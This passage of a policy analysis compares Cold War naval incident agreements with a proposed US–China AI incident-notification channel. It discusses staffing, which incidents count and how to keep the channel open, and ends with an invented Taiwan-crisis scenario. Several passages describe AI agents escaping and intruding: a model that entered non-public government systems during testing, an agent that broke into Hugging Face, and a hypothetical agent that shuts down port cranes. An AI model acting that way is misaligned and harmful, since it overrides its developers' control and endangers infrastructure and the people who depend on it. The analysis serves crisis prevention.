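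Another advantage of the naval agreement was that Soviet naval officers had a selfish reason to protect the meetings from their own government. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement politically because it gave the navy a direct relationship with the US Navy that the other Soviet services lacked. Few people on the Chinese side had a comparable reason to defend the 1998 maritime agreement.

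### The 1998 US–China maritime agreement

Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It copied the yearly meetings, alternating hosts and confidentiality of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because it did not want to suggest a second Cold War.

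It also left out the signals and the detailed rules of behaviour. Redden and Saunders describe it as vaguer than the 1972 agreement and say the two sides expected different things from it. The Soviet and American navies had agreed on what counted as a violation before they began meeting to discuss violations, but the Chinese and American delegations began meeting before they had agreed on this. In *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, Doshi (2020) judges most US–China crisis mechanisms substantially weaker than the US–Soviet ones they imitate.

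In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 spy plane collided near Hainan. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the agreement appears to have helped neither to prevent the collision nor to resolve it. The American ambassador negotiated the release of the EP-3's crew, whom China held for 11 days. Military contacts then stopped for more than a year, according to Redden and Saunders, although Pedrozo records that officers discussed the collision in Guam that September, at a special meeting under the agreement.

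In March 2009 a Chinese navy ship, two vessels from civilian agencies and two cargo ships surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag its underwater cable, then stopped in its path. Pedrozo uses this case to argue that an agreement with China copied from the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement would not have worked. Most of the harassment came from agencies outside the defence ministry from 2005 to 2009, and later from civilian boats acting on official direction. An agreement between navies would not have bound any of them.

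In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministers agreed on the missing rules for ships, including the ban on simulated attacks, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Both navies also adopted a set of signals that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed. But risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft increased from 2021 onward.

Adding the rules therefore did not solve the problem, which supports Redden and Saunders's 2012 argument that China harassed American ships and planes on purpose, to discourage surveillance near its coast. The Soviet Union had wanted free movement at sea as much as the United States did, and it watched American coasts in turn. China had no equivalent interest or patrols, and it believed that the American patrols were illegal. Redden and Saunders thought this might change within 10 to 15 years as China's navy spread across the world. Chinese warships have since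 operated off Alaska, so Beijing may be gaining an interest in the rules that it lacked in 2001.

Winkler (2023) also blames the rank of the signatories. The 1972 agreement bound the two governments, while the 1998 agreement bound only two ministries, so Chinese leaders could tell theirs to break off contact. They have usually done so over Taiwan, most recently when China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022. But Putin suspended a ratified treaty in 2023, so a more senior signature offers limited protection.

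### How AI compares

The AI incident channel could be as narrow as the 1972 naval rules, even though the wider AI dialogue is not. But neither government has yet defined an AI incident. The naval negotiators had an easier job because everyone already knew what a collision was, and their other rules described acts that sailors had been complaining about for years.

The United States and China are more equally exposed in AI than they were in the South China Sea, since each government has something to fear from the other's companies. Publicity is a bigger problem. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was also announced at a summit, but admirals then handled it out of public view. The two presidents will probably keep citing the AI dialogue as an achievement, though a working-level channel might drop out of the news.

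AI is furthest from meeting the condition that operators be in charge. An admiral who received a Soviet complaint could order his pilots to stay farther away, but an American official who received a Chinese warning about a runaway agent would have to call the company that built it and rely on its engineers' account. Washington can force a company to act, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos, but the official would not control the system or know much about it. Pedrozo's objection about the cargo ships also applies, because a promise between two governments does not directly bind the private parties most likely to cause trouble.

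AI accidents are also much harder to recognise than naval ones. Warships fly flags, carry numbers on their hulls and move slowly enough for a captain to ask what is going on. A hospital whose computers fail may not know for days that an AI agent caused the failure. Even then, investigators might not know which company's model it was, which country it ran in, or whether somebody had told it to attack.

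In 1989 Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on dangerous military activities that covered, among other things, interference with each other's military communications. A side that suffers interference may notify the other, whose officers then check whether their own activities are the cause. If so, they must take "expeditious measures to terminate the interference", according to the text reproduced by the European Leadership Network. The complaining side does not have to prove who caused the interference or why. Under a similar rule for AI, officials who received a notice would have to ask every laboratory in their country that might be responsible.

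## How an AI incident channel could stay open in a crisis

Washington and Beijing have published no procedure for the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, only one sentence each in their lists of summit results. Bessent later said that either side should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working.

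Berkowitz reported that some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". American officials had proposed a "notification mechanism", according to Dominican Republic Post's *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). The difference matters in a crisis because a phone call fails if the other side won't pick up, as happened after the 2023 balloon incident, while a written notice only needs somebody to read it.

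*Call me, maybe?*, a Founders Pledge study for charitable donors, found little empirical evidence on whether hotlines work. Ruhl (2024) explains in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that governments classify most crisis messages and that nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. Arguments about how to design a channel therefore rest on a few known failures and a lot of guesswork.

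### Which incidents count

Xiao suggested a broad list: major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. The fullest proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, is narrower. Karson and Koh wrote it at the research group IAPS after the May summit. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

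In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and testing exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Xiao's list would probably cover this as unexpected behaviour, but Karson and Koh's definition would not, because the model endangered nobody. Still, if the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would surely have preferred a warning from Washington to discovering the intrusion themselves.

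Karson and Koh also want other channels to handle clearly hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. This is sensible in principle, since neither government will use a safety line to discuss its own spying. But in the first hours of a break-in, the victim may not know whether it is an accident or an attack. If officials can keep a case out of the channel by calling it an attack, those who mistake an accident for an attack will lose the channel that is supposed to prevent that mistake. The channel should therefore cover unclear cases too.

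It would be easier to require notice from the country the agent came from. A government would notify the other whenever it learned that an agent from its territory was operating without authorization on the other country's computers. The victim would not have to prove intent, and the notifying government would usually know whether anyone had sent the agent on purpose. Beijing has a domestic category to build on, since China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh.

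### What Kimmel's 13 experts thought possible

The governments could also begin with the topics that experienced people think the two sides can discuss. The seven former American officials whom Kimmel polled in September 2026 had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. They and the six Track II participants rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

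Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, though the Track II group saw the topics as more urgent. They differed mainly on feasibility. The former officials were hopeful only about nuclear risk and repairs to open-source software.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that AI models help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
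- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because officials can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

The small sample limits what these results can support. If one former official had given a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. If individual scores typically vary by about a point, the two groups' averages on a single topic would have to differ by roughly 1.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The Track II group's optimism across nearly all twelve topics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one optimistic respondent can raise the group's average on every topic.

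Another limit is that Kimmel recruited the groups through contacts and referrals, and people who give their time to unofficial dialogue probably believe in it more than most. All seven former officials were American, so the poll is little evidence of what Chinese officials consider feasible.

Kimmel also asked about progress in a dialogue, which is harder to achieve than delivering a warning. Two governments that cannot agree on how to test a model could still warn each other if one escaped. The poll is most useful for choosing which kinds of alert to start with. Theft or misuse of a powerful model by criminals or terrorists is a good candidate, because experts with quite different experience of China could accept it.

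### Who answers

Ruhl thought the two countries could either build a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they already have. Their presidents have had a secure link since 1998, and their defence ministries agreed on one in 2008, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Using these lines would save time and money. But Karson and Koh point out that calls on the defence line require 48 hours' notice, and that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001. The people at either end would also know little about AI.

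The emergency contacts that Xiao proposed would be a smaller start and could grow into a formal crisis mechanism. This suits two governments that are still working out which agency is responsible for what. The contacts would also help with what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know the most about advanced AI but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. To be useful, the contacts would need to be able to reach the right engineers at any hour.

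Karson and Koh propose that the State Department host the American end of the channel, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has testing agreements with the main American laboratories. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews models before release. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction centers, so it has experience staffing a desk around the clock.

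The Chinese half of this arrangement is its weak point, because the foreign ministry announced the closures of 2022. Karson and Koh suggest that the Cyberspace Administration lead instead, which would put technical staff in direct contact with the Americans. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party body and a state body, and they propose that it take part as a state body.

If the ministry does lead, the choice of department matters. Its North America department, which led the Geneva talks in 2024, is responsible for the whole relationship with Washington. Its arms control department would be a more technical choice and, according to Karson and Koh, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. But Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington in 2024, so a specialist department offers limited protection against suspension.

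A channel can close without any quarrel between Washington and Beijing. The Geneva channel and the State Department post behind it did not survive the 2025 change of administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Bessent personally pushed for the new channel in the talks before the September summit. If its contacts are all people close to him, it could close when he leaves office.

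### Whether a message needs a reply

Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, used only for communication, and free of enforceable commitments. That makes it easier to agree on, and neither side takes on a duty that the other could accuse it of breaking. But a government could receive a warning and say nothing, and the sender would not know whether anyone had read it.

A duty to acknowledge messages would solve most of this with little effort. The receiving computer could send a receipt automatically, without an official's approval. That matters in a system where, as Victor Cha suspects, nobody wants to take bad news to the top. If nobody replied after the receipt, the sender would know that the silence was a decision and not a technical fault. American officials could not be sure of this when Chinese officers didn't answer in 2022.

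A duty to give a substantive reply would be much harder to keep. In the first hours the honest answer is often "we don't know", and officials dislike putting that in writing to a rival. They might commit to saying when they will next be in touch.

Karson and Koh want routine exchanges in ordinary times, so that staff know each other and the format before anything goes wrong. Regular exchanges would also make a closure easier to notice, because the daily messages would stop. If people used the line only in emergencies, outsiders and even the other government might not notice a closure until an emergency came.

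### Whether Beijing could exempt the channel

Washington could ask for a clause barring either side from suspending the channel over unrelated disputes. Breaking it would be embarrassing, and officials who wanted to keep the channel open could cite it in internal meetings. But Beijing would have to accept in writing the principle that Wang Yi rejected when Kerry put it to him. Geopolitechs observed that Chinese officials seem to have seen the 2024 AI talks as something like the earlier climate dialogues, a technical discussion that was also a "cooperation pillar" of the relationship, while the Americans saw a specialised channel for managing risk.

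The two governments could get much of the same protection by putting the AI incident channel in its own short agreement, as they plan to do for military crisis communication. China's list of summit results puts the dialogue and the channel in one item, so a ministry that suspended that item would close both. With a separate agreement, Beijing could cancel a round of dialogue in anger and keep the channel open without having to explain why. Karson and Koh would accept a channel within the dialogue or alongside it, but one alongside it is clearly more likely to survive a crisis.

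Another method is an agreement that creates a duty to warn that doesn't depend on any particular line, so a government that closed the line would still have to give the warning by some other route. Ruhl's model is the 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and planned missile launches, using the hotline they already had. Ruhl wanted a similar AI agreement that could also cover major training runs and new military systems, though it would be hard to get both governments to accept those additions because they would reveal what each side was building.

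### How much a second channel helps

If a channel stayed open for 48 months on average and then closed for 15, about as long as Beijing withheld drug cooperation after August 2022, it would be closed for 15 of every 63 months, or about 24 percent of the time. If a second channel were closed equally often, and the two closed independently, both would be closed at once about 6 percent of the time (0.24 × 0.24).

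Real closures are not independent, because one dispute usually leads a government to close several channels. In 2022, Beijing closed eight in one announcement. If the second channel were also closed for, say, 70 percent of the time that the first was, both would be closed about 17 percent of the time. The fallback would then remove less than a third of the gap instead of three-quarters.

Closures also tend to come during crises, when a warning matters most. Suppose an incident that one side might misread is three times as likely in a closed month as in an open one. The 15 closed months in each cycle then carry as much risk as 45 open months, compared with the 48 months that are actually open. About 48 percent of these incidents would therefore happen while the channel is closed, about twice the share of months it is closed. These numbers are invented, but any positive link between crises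 and closures would make the closed months' share of incidents larger than their share of the time.

Shortening closures may also be a simpler remedy than adding a second channel. Halving their length helps as much as doubling the time between them, because either change cuts the share of time the channel is closed from 24 to about 14 percent. An exemption clause is meant to make closures rarer, but Beijing resists such clauses on principle. Closures would be shorter under a rule that every suspension lapses after three months unless the government publicly renews it. If Beijing let each suspension lapse, the channel would be closed for 3 months in 51, or about 6 percent of the time. Beijing could keep renewing, but it would have to restate its anger publicly every three months, whereas now it can keep a channel shut by doing nothing.

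### Embassies, experts and laboratories

Embassies are the most dependable replacement, because the two governments have kept them open whenever other channels have closed since 2022, but they are slow. A diplomat carrying a message about a runaway agent to a ministry may need hours to reach anyone who understands it, and the message may lose its technical detail on the way. A prepared form with blanks for the addresses the agent is using and how to block it would help a great deal.

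Track II experts understand the subject, and their number has grown. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. But Xiao warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and may fear that joining such talks will make later travel harder, and recommends virtual platforms or meetings in third countries. Fears about travel would grow in a crisis, but experts could still confirm informally that a warning was genuine, which might matter a lot to an official who doubted it.

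Laboratories could act faster than any government, because their engineers can shut a model down. By Xiao's account, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. This required no hotline because anyone could download the model. Direct contact between companies would be harder. An American company that sent attack details to a Chinese rival in a crisis would risk trouble at home, and a Chinese company might wait for official permission before replying. The two governments could reduce the delay by stating in advance that companies may exchange a short list of emergency facts.

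Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested, according to EconoTimes, that the two sides start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A list of facts to share in an emergency would be a reasonable first exercise.

### An escaped agent during a Taiwan crisis

In this invented case, Chinese forces are exercising around Taiwan and Beijing has suspended the AI dialogue. An American company is testing an unreleased agent, which escapes and breaks into computers in several countries, including some that run the cranes at Xiamen, a Chinese port facing Taiwan. The company notices after three hours and tells the US government two hours later.

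The table compares two designs. In the first, the channel is part of the dialogue, the trade negotiators run it, and nobody has defined an incident or promised to acknowledge messages. In the second, the channel has its own agreement, and technical agencies in both countries staff desks that exchange written notices with automatic receipts.

| Hours after the escape | Channel inside the suspended dialogue | Separate notice desks |
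|---|---|---|
| 5 | American officials argue over whether this counts and whether to call during a suspension | The American desk sends the agent's addresses and a way to block it; a receipt comes back |
| 8 | The cranes stop; a call to the Chinese trade team goes unanswered | The Chinese desk has warned port operators; some cranes stop |
| 14 | The American embassy delivers a general message to the foreign ministry | The Americans report that the company has shut the agent down |
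| 20 | The message reaches Chinese technical staff | Chinese technical staff check the American account against their own records |

Under the first design, an American attack is the best explanation Chinese commanders have for the stopped cranes for twelve hours. Under the second, Beijing receives an American explanation three hours before the cranes stop, but this helps only if the technical agency quickly passes it to the armed forces.

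The second design could still fail because Beijing might not believe the warning, since an attacker could also claim that the incident was an accident. The most convincing part of the notice is therefore the method for blocking the agent, because a government that had launched an attack would be unlikely to explain how to stop it. Washington would also find this part the hardest to send, because the company might object to revealing how its agent works and American commanders might object to helping a port that Chinese forces are using.

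Beijing could also order its staff to stop answering. That would cut off communication by telephone, but if the channel used written notices, Chinese officials could refuse to reply and still read what arrived. Beijing could then show its displeasure without missing incoming notices. A good agreement would make this the normal form of suspension, in which an angry government stops sending routine messages but keeps its desk staffed.

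The reverse case is harder because if a Chinese company's agent stopped cranes in Los Angeles during the same crisis, a Chinese official would have to admit it to the Americans, and would probably ask several superiors first. A standing instruction might shorten that wait, though a receipt or exemption clause would not. In calm times, leaders could approve a short notice in which officials would say only that an agent from Chinese territory may be involved and how to block it. Staff on both sides could rehearse with small cases like the Australian one, where an early admission would cause a company some embarrassment but do a government almost no harm.
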